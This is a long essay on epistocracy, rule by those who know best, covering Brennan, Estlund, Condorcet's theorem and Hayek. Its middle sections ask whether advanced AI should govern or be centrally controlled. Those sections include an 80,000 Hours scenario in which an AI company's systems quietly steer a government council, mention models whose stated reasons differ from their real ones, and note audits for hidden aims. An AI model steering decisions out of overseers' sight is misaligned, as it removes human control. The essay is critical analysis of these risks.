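Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues from the rights of the governed rather than the merits of the wise. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. He argues that no defendant should have to accept such a verdict, even if it happens to be correct. From this he derives a competence principle: it is unjust to take someone's life, liberty or property by force, or to greatly change their prospects, through a decision made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made by anyone incompetently or unreasonably.

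Elections also have serious consequences for people who can't escape them, because voters choose governments, and governments can start wars and turn recessions into depressions. But a voter has little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never changes the result. Brennan concludes that universal suffrage is unjust and suggests requiring citizens to pass an exam on basic social science and facts about the candidates before they vote. He compares this to a minimum voting age, which in most democracies excludes 17-year-olds even though some of them know more about politics than many adults do.

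The comparison with juries is weaker than it first appears. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* objects that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. Brennan's principle applies to each decision as well as to the people who make it, and a citizen could pass an economics exam and then vote out of spite. Courts can question jurors and order retrials, but these checks are impossible with millions of secret ballots. The paper proposes giving political parties the main responsibility instead. If every party offered a sound programme, voters could choose competently without knowing very much.

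The comparison with a voting age also has a weakness, because everyone who lives long enough passes the age test, while some adults might fail an examination all their lives. Brennan accepts that members of oppressed minorities might fail more often, but he blames the oppression, not the examination, and points out that the same is true of medical qualifications for surgeons. But someone who fails the voter examination loses one of the main ways to correct the disadvantage that made them fail, whereas someone who fails to become a surgeon can still vote for better schools.

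Someone would also have to write the examination, and Brennan admits that parties might use it to exclude their opponents. The precedent is bad, since officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Brennan also admits that nobody knows whether the examination would produce better or worse results than universal suffrage, and he suggests trying it in one state first, perhaps New Hampshire.

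### What makes the expert the boss?

Estlund accepts that there are better political answers and that some people know them better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what someone ought to eat and still have no right to make them eat it. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and superior knowledge is not enough by itself.

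An epistocrat could reply that knowledge sometimes does justify force, as when a bystander drags a stranger out of the path of a car. Estlund therefore needs a principle that explains why politics is different. He proposes that nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified point of view can be false, but not crazy or vicious, so a racist's objection to equal rights doesn't count. Even if the pope knows God's will, it would be wrong to force atheists to obey laws based on Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt the doctrine. Reasonable people also disagree about who the political experts are, so even real experts can't justify their rule to everyone who deserves a justification.

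Even if knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to rule, Estlund sees a reason to hold elections instead of tossing a coin, which would be fair to everyone and much cheaper. His reason is that people expect voters, after a public debate, to do better than chance. He compares democracy to a trial by jury. A proper verdict binds the jailer even if it is wrong, partly because trials are a fairly good way to find out who is guilty. In the same way, a citizen may have a duty to pay an unfair tax if a properly working democracy passed it after open discussion. Estlund calls this view epistemic proceduralism. It requires democracy to be the most accurate of the methods acceptable to all qualified points of view, but not the most accurate method of all.

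Estlund's objection depends largely on which points of view count as qualified, and he deliberately leaves the list open. If the list is long, somebody qualified will probably object to every form of government, including democracy, but a short list lets whoever draws it up decide the dispute in advance. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the objection doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. Landa and Pevnick (2019) doubt that people have to choose between democracy and epistocracy. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy itself gives power to people who know more, and that Estlund's objections don't apply to it.

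Brennan replies that he never claimed experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people shouldn't be. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that some qualified people could object to any voter examination. But he thinks the injustice to them is about as small as that of a voting age, and much smaller than the injustice of making people obey an incompetent electorate.

The reply doesn't fully answer the question of what makes anyone boss. In a country of 100 voters, each has 1% of the votes. If 40 of them lose their votes by failing an exam, the other 60 have about 1.7% each. The people who pass gain the power that the others lose, and they must then explain why the others should obey them. Their best explanation would be that they govern better, but Brennan admits he doesn't have the evidence for that.

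### When does an expert have authority?

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, also rejects the third claim, but without Estlund's list of qualified points of view. He separates the question of whether people have a duty to obey someone because she is an expert from the question of whether experts should fill offices that people already have some other reason to obey.

Expertise can create a duty to obey. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can tell the person in the next seat how to do it. That person ought to follow the doctor's orders, because he ought to try to save a life and will do it much better with the doctor's help. So an expert has this kind of authority only over people who would do better by obeying.

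People who obey an expert will do better only if they can tell who the expert is. Someone who is right 60% of the time when he decides for himself might instead follow either an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a charlatan, who is right 30% of the time. If he can't tell them apart and picks one at random, he will still be right 60% of the time. He gains from obeying only if he is better than chance at recognising the expert.

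People can often recognise technical experts without sharing their skill. Someone who couldn't make a shoe can tell whether it fits. A technical expert can tell people how to avoid an infection if they want to avoid it, but a government also tells people what they must do and punishes them if they refuse, so it has to judge which aims matter most. A ruler who claimed authority from expertise would therefore need to be an expert on morality too. People can check someone's record of moral judgements mainly by comparing it with their own considered views. Those who disagree about abortion or inheritance tax will disagree about whose record is good, so they will pick different experts. Each of them might be right to follow someone, but a government needs most of its citizens to have a duty to obey the same person.

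A society could try to avoid this disagreement by teaching everyone to obey people with some visible mark, such as a certain degree, without explaining that it is a sign of wisdom. Children obey their parents in much the same way. Viehoff doubts such an arrangement would work for long. If the mark brings power, ambitious people will get it without bothering to become wise. The citizens won't notice, because they never knew what the mark was supposed to show, and the rulers won't want to tell them.

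The argument about moral disagreement may be too pessimistic in the long run. Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, and so can see that the abolitionists had better judgement than their opponents. But this agreement came too late to help a citizen of 1800 decide whom to obey, and someone who was right about slavery could be wrong about another moral question. Viehoff also grants that his argument depends on the moral disagreement found in modern societies. It would have much less force in a small community that shared one religion.

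Viehoff doesn't think that experts have a right to office either. Even if expertise deserves a reward, as the fastest runner may deserve a prize, that reward need not be political office. Still, voters have good reason to prefer reliable candidates. If citizens already accept an office's authority, they benefit from having a reliable person in it, even if they can't tell how reliable she is. This is a good defence of bodies such as central banks, where experts use powers that a legislature gave them and can take back, but it doesn't support experts who claim power without such an office. The argument also gives reformers a reason for caution. Citizens may accept an office's authority only because they had an equal part in choosing who holds it, so a change that improves decisions slightly but ends that equality could destroy the office's authority.

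### Can a crowd know more than its experts?

Some defenders of democracy attack the second claim instead. Aristotle suggested that many ordinary people together might judge better than a few excellent ones, just as a feast with many contributors can be better than one provided by a single person. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet made the idea precise. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has a more than 50% chance of being right. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

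With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters, the same sum covers every case in which at least 51 are right:

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The result is about 98%, so these mediocre voters together are right more often than a single expert who is right 90% of the time.

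The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such voters its chance is less than one in a thousand. The theorem doesn't show that everyone should vote, either. A majority of eleven experts who are each right 80% of the time is right almost 99% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of the 101 ordinary voters.

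Independence matters even more than the size of the group. Suppose some of the 101 voters copy the same newspaper, which is also right 60% of the time, while the rest still judge for themselves. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the copiers are now all wrong at the same time. If 10 voters copy the newspaper, the majority's chance of being right falls from 98% to about 92%. With 20 copiers it is 73%, and with 30 it is 61%, hardly better than one voter alone. Real voters share newspapers, parties and friends, and experts share textbooks and teachers, so a committee of economists may also be much less reliable than its size suggests.

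A related argument, which its supporters call the miracle of aggregation, doesn't require most voters to know anything. Suppose 9,800 voters choose between two candidates at random and 200 well-informed voters all choose the better one. The random votes nearly cancel out, and the better candidate wins about 98% of the time. But if each uninformed voter has a 52% chance of choosing the worse candidate, the better one wins only about 3% of the time. Brennan thinks real uninformed voters are biased like this. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan and the political scientist Scott Althaus, who found that people who know little about economics or politics err in particular directions rather than at random.

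*Architects and Engineers* (Moore, 2021) describes the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman's objection that Caplan measures voters' ignorance by comparing their opinions with those of economists, as if whatever economists believe must be true. If economists share a mistake, voters who avoid it will look ignorant. Still, an error of two percentage points was enough to ruin the result in the example, so anyone who relies on the miracle has to show that voters' mistakes cancel out almost perfectly. Even Estlund, who defends democracy, doesn't think Condorcet's theorem applies to real elections.

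In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers will outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals think too much alike. In their model, a group searches for the best solution to a problem, with each member improving on the last one's work. Suppose there are three possible solutions, worth 50, 80 and 100. An expert can get from 50 to 80 but then gets stuck. A weaker problem-solver gets stuck at 50 but can get from 80 to 100. If each starts equally often from each solution, the expert scores 87 on average and the weaker person 83. Two copies of the expert get stuck at the same point and still score 87, while the expert and the weaker person together always reach 100. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to defend democracy, arguing that if nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking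 a problem will need, the simplest way to include them is to include everyone.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions and that we learn little from it about real groups. The assumptions favour the random group because they guarantee that someone can always improve on the solution the group is stuck on, and that everyone will recognise the improvement. In politics, people often mistake a worse solution for a better one and persuade others to adopt it. An epistocrat can also accept that diversity matters and appoint experts who think in different ways. Hong and Page's result is a good reason to worry about a ruling group whose members all have the same training, but it is a weak argument for universal suffrage.

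### Knowledge that planners lack

All these models assume that somebody can put the problem in front of the voters or the experts. Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which makes the point about local knowledge that Frey relies on, challenges this assumption. A shipper knows which vessel has spare room this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge would be out of date before it reached a ministry. Prices let people use it anyway. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of buyers use less without knowing why.

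Hayek's argument counts against epistocracy because even the best economist doesn't know what the shipper knows. But it is not an argument for democracy, since an elected government that plans the economy lacks that knowledge too. Prices also have limits, because they give more weight to the wants of people with more money and ignore harms nobody has to pay for, such as factory smoke.

James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist, studied what happens when a state acts on simplified knowledge. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single kind of tree, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew very well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile. Peasants also lost the firewood,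 grazing and medicine that the old forest had provided. Scott called practical knowledge of a particular place *metis*, after a Greek word for cunning, and thought official plans usually leave it out.

Scott attributed the worst disasters to a combination of an oversimplified picture of society, a confident belief in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to use force and a society too weak to resist. Oversimplification happens everywhere, but it does much more damage where nobody can object. He didn't conclude that experts are always wrong. He also thought that large companies simplify the world for their own purposes, so he was less confident than Hayek that markets protect local knowledge. Local knowledge is also sometimes false, and villagers who understand their soil well may be wrong about what causes cholera.

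### Facts, wants and values

Plato's comparison of the ruler with a pilot combines several kinds of knowledge. A pilot can know how to reach a harbour without knowing which harbour the passengers want, or whether he may take them somewhere else for their own good. Plato would answer that the philosopher knows which harbour is best, so the passengers' wishes don't settle the matter. He compared politicians who only study what the public likes to the keeper of a huge animal, who learns its moods and calls this wisdom. He was right that popularity doesn't make a policy good. But a ruler still needs to know what people want, because a policy that ignores their wishes may make them miserable, and people usually know their own wishes best.

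Suppose a government is considering a reservoir that would flood a valley. Engineers can estimate how much water it would hold and how likely a drought is. The people in the valley know much more about what they would lose. Neither group's knowledge settles whether a city's need for water justifies forcing several hundred people out of their homes. An engineer who says the reservoir "must" be built is also making that moral judgement, and her training gives her no special skill at it.

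Even the factual part is difficult, because it includes facts about how people will behave. In Moore's summary, Friedman argues that anyone who wants to solve a social problem has to know whether it is serious, what causes it, what would reduce it, and what the remedy would cost and what unintended harm it would do. All but the first depend on predicting people's actions, which depend on beliefs the expert may not know about. If the families in the valley expect the compensation to be a trick, they may refuse an offer that an economist considers generous. Moore notes that Friedman's criticism also applies to ordinary voters, and thinks it risks becoming an objection to nearly all modern politics. The criticism gives experts a reason to be modest, but it doesn't show that voters know any better how a policy will turn out.

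Many governments try to keep these kinds of knowledge apart by letting elected politicians choose the aims and experts choose the means. In Britain, for instance, the government sets a target for inflation and the Bank of England decides what interest rate will meet it. The division is useful but never complete. When the Bank's experts decide how quickly to bring inflation down, they also decide how many people may lose their jobs.

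## Does advanced AI strengthen the case for rule by those who know best?

Plato, Mill and Brennan wrote about human experts, who have careers to protect and prejudices they may not notice. Their argument has two new versions for advanced AI. The first is that an AI system could itself be the expert, so it should make policy or even govern. The second is that AI is so dangerous that the people who understand it best should control it. These need separate answers, because someone who would never let an AI system govern might still want a single careful company to hold the most powerful ones.

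### An AI as the expert

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) imagines rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any human or group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by such an AI.

Advanced AI would weaken some of the objections to rule by those who know best. Mill's extra votes would have favoured the interests of bankers and employers, but an AI has no salary and belongs to no class. The objection that a crowd can know more than an expert fails because this AI, by definition, also outperforms the crowd. Hayek doubted that planners could ever gather what shippers and foremen know, but a system connected to every port and factory might gather much more of it than a ministry can.

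Estlund's objection holds up better. People who disagree about abortion or inheritance tax could reasonably doubt the machine's moral judgement, and a long record of accurate forecasts wouldn't show that they were wrong. The definition also assumes that decisions on such questions can be correct and that somebody could tell which ones are.

Donahue asks what would still be wrong with epistocracy if it worked perfectly. He answers that a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, needs the chance to build a record of moral achievement, and that no form of epistocracy gives it enough of that chance. For example, the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, after decades of petitions, boycotts and argument. If an infallible AI had ordered abolition in 1780 and the British had obeyed, abolition would not have been their moral achievement.

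The same example shows the limits of the objection. The people enslaved in 1780 would have had good reason to prefer freedom fifty years sooner to a moral achievement for Britain. Collective achievement can't outweigh every improvement in decisions, so the objection is most convincing where the AI is only slightly better than the voters or where the voters' mistakes can be corrected later.

Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* raises a related objection to AI that would identify citizens' judgements and act on them. Even if the AI identified those judgements accurately, people might not have formed them by debating with one another as equals. If an AI could predict a referendum's result almost perfectly from people's messages, cancelling the vote would save money, but nobody would have decided anything or had to answer the other side's arguments.

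### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* discusses systems that governments already use. He defines algocracy as a system of government in which computer programs gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. It doesn't require robots to seize power. Critics often object that such programs collect personal data in secret, but Danaher worries more that people can't understand how the programs work, even when nobody is hiding anything. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

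He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. Shopkeepers group similar goods together, but Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room. This appears to be more efficient, and everyone understands its purpose, but workers can find an item only by following the route the software plans.

A tax office could end up in the same position if a program chose whom to audit and caught more cheats than human inspectors did. Danaher thinks that because the state can punish taxpayers, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors the program relies on, not just be told that it finds likely evaders. This is difficult because companies protect their programs as trade secrets and officials fear that cheats will learn how to avoid detection. Machine-learning systems also often produce no rule that a person could read, and each program depends on many others. Unlike the systems Danaher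 had in mind in 2016, AI models can now give reasons in fluent English, but these aren't always the reasons that produced the answer.

Requiring a human to approve each decision may not help much. An official who can't tell why the program chose a taxpayer has little basis for rejecting the choice. The law could allow only programs that specialists understand, but then citizens and judges would depend on the specialists, which is epistocracy again. Danaher's best hope is to combine a legal right of review with technologies that improve people's own understanding, but he doubts the technologies will arrive in time.

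*The Threat of Algocracy* describes a trade-off and doesn't propose banning such systems, since better tax collection pays for public services, and a well-designed program might treat minorities more fairly than an inspector who is unaware of his own bias. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes one side of that trade-off, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. On that view, a taxpayer with a fair appeal might have no complaint about an unreadable program. In practice, both views often require that someone be able to explain the program's decision, because an appeal is useless if nobody can say what the program counted against the taxpayer. They differ on systems that accuse nobody, such as one that times traffic lights.

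### Sætra's magical box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds a case for AI policymaking from three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first task of politics is to find out what these are.
2. It should adopt the policies that serve those values best.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain areas of science, engineering and economics.

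If all three are true, AI should make policy in those areas. Sætra doesn't think the third is true yet, and says his argument has no force until it is. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, rejects the idea that better data and more powerful computers would eventually let AI take charge of politics.

To test the argument, Sætra imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People give it goals, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody understands how it works. One might object that people need politics to live well, or that they won't accept a government they have no part in. Machines may also be incapable of morality, nobody could follow the box's reasoning, and nobody would be accountable for its mistakes.

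Sætra thinks these objections can be met. Few people take part in making policy now, politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they don't understand, and software already helps decide who gets bail or a loan. He even expects AI technocracy to increase participation, because ordinary people can debate a society's goals more easily than the details of tax law.

Danaher had already answered the comparison with today's officials by arguing that a fault in present government is no reason to accept a worse version of that fault. Sætra replies that the box only has to be better than present government. But a minister who distrusts one economist can consult another, who may notice something different. A government with only one box could not get a second opinion of the same quality.

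Setting the box's goals is a bigger problem. Sætra gives the example of an AI that sets speed limits to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. These aims conflict, since a limit of five miles an hour would prevent nearly all deaths, so somebody must decide how much delay is worth accepting to save a life. Suppose a lower limit would save three lives a year and delay drivers by a total of two million hours. It is justified if a life is worth a million hours of delay, but not if a life is worth half a million. Almost every policy depends on a number like this, which most electorates have never discussed. If citizens voted only on fundamental values, they would leave thousands of these choices to whoever set up the system.

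Sætra accepts AI technocracy only if people keep control of society's basic aims, some human body supervises the machine, and there is a backup in case it fails. He points out that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many machine-learning models because they had been trained on normal behaviour. He also concedes that putting AI in power partly puts its makers in power, and that most of them want profit. He thinks no particular group could object to rule by the magical box, because it has no maker. Real AI systems do have makers, so the thought experiment leaves out one of the main reasons to object to their rule.

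### Who rules when an AI rules?

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells an animated story in which a superintelligent yogurt gains supreme power over the United States. Carvalho thinks it is more illuminating to see the yogurt as the human elite that AI will make powerful than as AI itself, which is how most viewers see it. He asks who will control the people who control the AI. *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?* (Bailey, 2019) describes a novel with a similar idea, Nick Harkaway's *Gnomon*, in which an apparently impartial algorithm polices Britain but a secret group is found to have been interfering with its decisions.

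A practical test of who rules is who can change the AI system's aims. If a company can retrain or replace the model, the company has the final say, even if it has never used that power. If a legislature can do so, and understands the system well enough to know when it should, then the legislature rules and the AI serves it, however capable the AI is. If nobody can, the owner has lost control, and nobody else can correct the system's mistakes either. 80,000 Hours worries that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values long after his death. It asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy.

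It will usually be misleading to say that "the AI rules", because a company or a government will control the AI. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about which of them should decide what Claude refuses to do, and neither proposed leaving that to Claude. In the republican tradition of political thought, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Citizens would be unfree in the same way if their government ran on a model that one company could alter whenever it liked, even if the company meant well.

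### Should the most careful people hold it?

The claim that those who best understand AI's dangers should control it doesn't require a machine that is wise about politics. It can be set out as an argument:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either by accident or through misuse.
2. Competition makes this more likely, because developers cut precautions to keep up and more people get dangerous tools.
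3. A single careful holder would be safer.
4. The people who understand the dangers best would be the most careful.
5. They should therefore control the technology, and others should not.

80,000 Hours wants to prevent extreme concentration of power but accepts much of this. It grants that a sole developer would have no competitor pressuring it to skimp on safety, that fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons, and that one country holding all the power would end the danger of war between great powers. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the point about safety, since a team with a large enough lead can take every precaution and still win.

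The risk of misuse grows with the number of people or groups that hold a dangerous system. If each holder has a 1% chance of misusing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n holders, which is 1% for one holder, about 5% for five and 63% for a hundred. So one holder is safer than five unless its misuse would do about five times as much harm. It might, because five holders can defend themselves and other people against one another, while nobody could resist a sole holder who decided to rule. The calculation is therefore a much better argument against a hundred holders than against five.

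The premise about who would be most careful is doubtful. If five developers are equally careful but each misjudges itself a little, the one that thinks it is much safer than the others probably overrates itself most. It also has the strongest reason to try to take sole control. Knowing about a danger also doesn't guarantee handling it carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic employ many people who study the risks of AI, and both still failed to prevent their models' break-ins in 2026. Less knowledgeable developers might have done worse, but a policy of trusting careful developers needs better evidence that they are careful than their expertise.

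80,000 Hours considers whether good people might end up in charge. They might be unusually competent, or might have taken power reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. It doesn't find this very convincing. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers would have no incentive to look after everyone else once their position was secure.

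The argument also omits how one party would gain sole control. Teams in the race model take fewer precautions if they fear being ruled by the winner, and 80,000 Hours warns that powerful actors might also attack their rivals to avoid losing. An attempt to create a safe monopoly could therefore cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a single holder, but if they could reach and enforce that agreement, they could probably also agree on safety rules for several holders.

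Understanding a danger doesn't give someone authority over others, any more than other expertise does. Smallpox shows that expertise and power can be separated. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. The World Health Organization inspects them, and its member states debate whether to destroy the stocks. Keeping the virus gives the virologists no power over anyone else's life. AI is harder to treat this way because, unlike the virus, it can earn money, influence voters and help its holder resist inspectors. Those are reasons for stricter outside control of an AI developer than of a smallpox laboratory.

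### A single Western project

People who want to centralise AI for safety often propose merging the leading developers in the United States and allied countries into one project to build AGI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this proposal in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). A merger would end racing among Western companies, but they thought its effect on the race with China was unclear, since China might respond by speeding up. They were also unsure whether a merger would improve security. A single project could devote more resources to protecting its model weights, but it might provoke larger and earlier attacks, and a government could also help separate companies protect theirs.

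The effect on power was clearer. A single project would have no Western rival, and the rest of the world would probably have less access to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson were very uncertain, but their best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good for this reason. They preferred to work on safeguards that would help whether there was one project or several.

A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how such a project might go wrong. In 2029, fearing that China will overtake it, the United States puts all its AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with another company, the council's economic models predict collapse and his proposal fails. By 2035 the executives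 of the two companies are steering every major decision, and almost nobody outside can tell. The story depends on nobody getting a reliable second opinion, which weakens it as a forecast but is a good reason for any central project to have advisers and auditors whose AI comes from a different supplier.

Some precautions can make AI safer without concentrating power. An audit can detect hidden aims in a model whether a person put them there or they arose by accident in training. The most dangerous capabilities could go to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, and safer ones to everybody. But stricter government oversight of companies would make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall. If that is right, the safety argument can justify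 restricting the most dangerous capabilities to a few supervised holders, but not to a single one.

### AI as an aid to citizens

AI could also weaken the case for rule by experts by making everyone else better informed. *Building Political Superintelligence* compares it to the printing press, which made information widely available, and predicts that AI will do the same for the ability to analyse it. It cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that American voters with more newspaper coverage knew more about their candidates and had harder-working representatives. An AI delegate might also watch council meetings for its user, comment on proposed regulations and claim benefits the user had never applied for.

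This would matter for Brennan's argument, which depends on most voters having little reason to study politics. If a voter could get a clear and accurate explanation of a tax plan in a minute, it would be easier to offer everyone that help than to take the vote away from those who fail an exam.

AI tools aren't yet reliable enough to guide political decisions. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes tests in which AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read a lot of the party's website and very little from established newspapers. Small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals reversed an AI's advice on how to vote. When a group of AI agents tried to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing else. Better design might solve these problems,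 but company ownership of the AI is a harder problem. A citizen who asks an AI delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it can't be sure it will.

Danaher doubted that personal AI assistants would restore citizens' understanding. Companies and governments have far more data, and most people would need somebody else to build their assistant. Open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, reduce dependence on any one supplier. They may also be good enough for many purposes, because finding a mistake in a government's plan is often easier than writing a better one. But if officials have much stronger models than the public, the gap in understanding between them could widen even as citizens learn more.

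Danaher also worried that people would simply obey AI systems. He noted that strong chess players did worse with a computer partner when they kept overruling it. According to Grabina (2023), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh similarly worries that AI will weaken citizens' ability to form their own political knowledge.

Obeying AI advice could make elections worse even if the advice were good. In the earlier example, 101 voters who judged independently and were each right 60% of the time produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. Suppose they all start following one AI model that is right 90% of the time. Each voter is now right more often, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because they all make the same mistakes. If they instead divide equally among three equally accurate models that err independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Real voters were never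 so independent, and models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true difference would be smaller. If everyone followed a single model, its owner could also decide elections by changing the advice.

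## How have critics explained experts' bids for power?

Sociologists and revolutionaries have asked why educated people keep claiming that those who know more should rule. Many have answered that the educated are a new class with its own interest in ruling. This explanation doesn't refute the claim, since a surgeon who recommends an operation may want the fee and still be right about the patient. But it gives everyone else a reason to check the claim, and it predicts what the group will do with power.

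Experts may seek power for reasons other than greed. The American sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied the quarrel between Karl Marx and the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. In *Marx's Last Battle*, Gouldner (1982) points out that people also seek power to give ideas they believe in the influence they think those ideas deserve. A sincere reformer may therefore ask for the same powers as a cynical one.

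### Government by scientists and industrialists

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman, made one of the first modern proposals for rule by experts. In 1819 he asked his readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its 3,000 best scientists, artists, engineers, bankers and craftsmen. He thought the country would need at least a generation to recover. Losing 30,000 princes, ministers, bishops, judges and rich landowners instead would sadden people, he argued, but it would not harm the state, because plenty of others could do their jobs.

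Saint-Simon proposed a parliament with three chambers. The first, with 300 members, 200 of them engineers, would propose public works. The second, with 300 scientists, would examine the proposals. The third, made up of leading industrialists, would carry out the projects and control taxation. He thought that modern industry made society depend on people who understood production, so power ought to pass to them and eventually would. Government would then become administration, because he believed that everyone who worked, from the banker to the labourer, wanted production to grow.

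The plan's weakness is that it assumes this common interest. A banker and a labourer may both gain from a new canal and still disagree about wages, taxes and whose land it should cross. A chamber of bankers and manufacturers that settles these questions is governing people as well as managing canals. Saint-Simon's former secretary, the philosopher Auguste Comte, hoped to avoid conflict in another way. According to Gouldner, he expected science to produce knowledge so certain that people would freely agree with it.

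### Bakunin's attack on the savants

Bakunin admired Comte's respect for science but thought that government by scientists would create a new priesthood. In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), he estimated that Russia, with 80 million people, had at most a few hundred first-rate scientists. To govern, a scientist would also have to understand society, and Bakunin doubted that there were more than 20 or 30 such people in all Europe. He thought they would probably quarrel, and that everyone else would suffer if they did agree. He also thought the typical specialist exaggerated his own knowledge, belittled other people's, and would become a tyrant given the chance.

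Bakunin, in *God and the State* (1871), objected to even the best case of rule by experts, an academy of the greatest scientists that made laws purely out of love of truth. He argued that science is always incomplete, so forcing people to live by its latest findings would harm them. People would also be obeying the laws out of reverence, without understanding them, and if they did understand them, they would no longer need the academy. Finally, power would corrupt the scientists. They would soon care more about keeping their position than about science, and they would keep it by making society "ever more stupid" and so more dependent on them.

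The third objection includes an idea that many later theories use, which is that people whose position depends on others' ignorance have a reason to keep them ignorant.

Bakunin applied this to Marx's followers, who wanted the workers to take over the state and the state to take over the economy. A state that ran the banks, trade, industry and farming would need extensive expertise. He predicted that "state engineers" would command industrial and agricultural armies of workers and become a new privileged class. Some of these rulers might be former workers, but they would stop thinking like workers once they governed. Taking property away from the rich would not prevent this new class from forming. In a passage that Gouldner quotes, Bakunin called education "mental capital", and he thought that unequal education alone would soon bring back all the other differences between classes.

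Bakunin did not object to expert advice. He would ask a bootmaker about boots and an engineer about railways, but he insisted on consulting several specialists, comparing their opinions and deciding for himself.

Bakunin's theory doesn't easily explain why educated people in particular are dangerous, because he also believed that everyone has an instinct for power and that it corrupts even sincere revolutionaries. If so, education helps people reach high office, but it isn't what makes them behave badly there. His remedies had drawbacks too. He was willing to let the higher sciences decline for a time after the revolution so that everybody could get a general education. He also wanted a loose federation of small communes to replace the state, but Gouldner doubts that it could have won or defended a revolution.

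### Marx's reply

In 1874 and 1875 Marx copied long extracts from Bakunin's book into a notebook and added his own comments. A Soviet journal printed the notebook, *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*, in 1926. Marx is mostly contemptuous in it, but he does answer Bakunin's argument. Bakunin had asked whether the whole working class would head the government, and Marx asked in return whether a whole trade union sits on its own executive committee. Bakunin had also claimed that workers who became rulers would cease to be workers. Marx replied that a factory owner doesn't cease to be a capitalist when he joins the town council.

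Both answers rely on Marx's view that one class rules another because of what it owns. He thought that without private ownership of factories there would be no classes, and running things would become a "business matter" that let nobody dominate others. Elections would continue, but they would be more like choosing the manager of a workers' cooperative. The workers would have to use force against the old owners until the economic basis of class had gone.

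Gouldner finds a flaw in Marx's comparison with the factory owner. An owner who goes into politics still receives his profits, so his interests stay the same, but a worker who leaves the factory for a political post gives up his wage and depends on the post. Marx also assumed that ownership is the only lasting source of one group's power over another, which Bakunin denied. Gouldner thinks Bakunin was closer to the truth on this point, since officials who control state property may be able to use it much as owners would.

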